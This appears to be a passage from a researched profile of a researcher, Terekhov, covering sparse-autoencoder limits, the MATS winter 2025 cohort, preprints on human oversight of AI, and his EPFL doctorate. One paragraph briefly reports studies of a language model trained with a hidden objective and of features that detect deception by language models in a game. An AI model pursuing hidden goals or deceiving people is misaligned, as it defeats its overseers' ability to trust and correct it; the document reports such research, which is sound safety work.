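Having too few features can cause a similar problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer features than the model has concepts will merge concepts that occur together. SDXL Turbo probably has such concepts, since tuxedos and jacket buttons appear together in pictures, but it is an open question whether 5,120 features are too few for the model.

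Other work from the cohort was more favourable. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and three of four teams uncovered it using tools that included sparse autoencoders. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features that were good at detecting deception by language models in a game, but changing them did not make the models lie less.

The image study is less vulnerable to that last problem, since its main evidence is that changing a feature changes the picture. The doubts about k and size apply more to its stronger claim, that the features are the concepts the network itself uses, because a feature that blends two concepts can work well for editing images and still describe the network poorly.

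### MATS and the 2025 preprints

Terekhov co-wrote two preprints on human oversight of AI systems, which the online bibliography CSAuthors dates to June and October 2025. The June preprint was his project with Zhen Ning David Liu, and its other authors are Gulcehre and Samuel Albanie. MATS lists it under its winter 2025 cohort.

Albanie was probably their mentor. A MATS page from November 2024 lists Albanie, then at Google DeepMind, among ten mentors for work on oversight and control, and none of the paper's other authors appears among that winter's mentors. The page does not match mentors with fellows, so the pairing is an inference from the joint paper.

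The cohort had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors. That winter MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability projects and increased the share on evaluations and on oversight and control. According to the MATS call for applications, the main phase ran full-time, at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley, California, from 6 January to 14 March 2025. Fellows met their mentor for at least an hour a week, attended seminars and received a $12,000 stipend, housing and office space. Each wrote a research plan describing an AI risk and how the project might reduce it, and gave a ten-minute talk at a closing symposium. Fellows could then apply for a four-month extension, by default in London, which depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and outside funding. The June preprint appeared during the extension period, but this does not establish that Terekhov took part in the extension.

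The interpretability paper came before MATS, so the dates do not fit a move from AI safety into interpretability. Terekhov's Hugging Face profile gives no sign of a later change of focus either. It shows activity from months after the October preprint, but its listed interests still do not include interpretability or the safety of multi-agent AI systems. People often leave such lists unchanged for years, so this is weak evidence about Terekhov's current work.

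### The doctorate

Gulcehre's EPFL directory entry dates Terekhov's doctorate to 2026 and lists Gulcehre as codirector, which implies that someone else also directed the thesis. Terekhov is not on the list of past doctoral students on West's EPFL page, which includes a 2026 graduate and a student West codirected, so West may not be the other director despite the joint paper. Gulcehre's entry does not give the other director's name, the thesis title, the defence date or Terekhov's present position.
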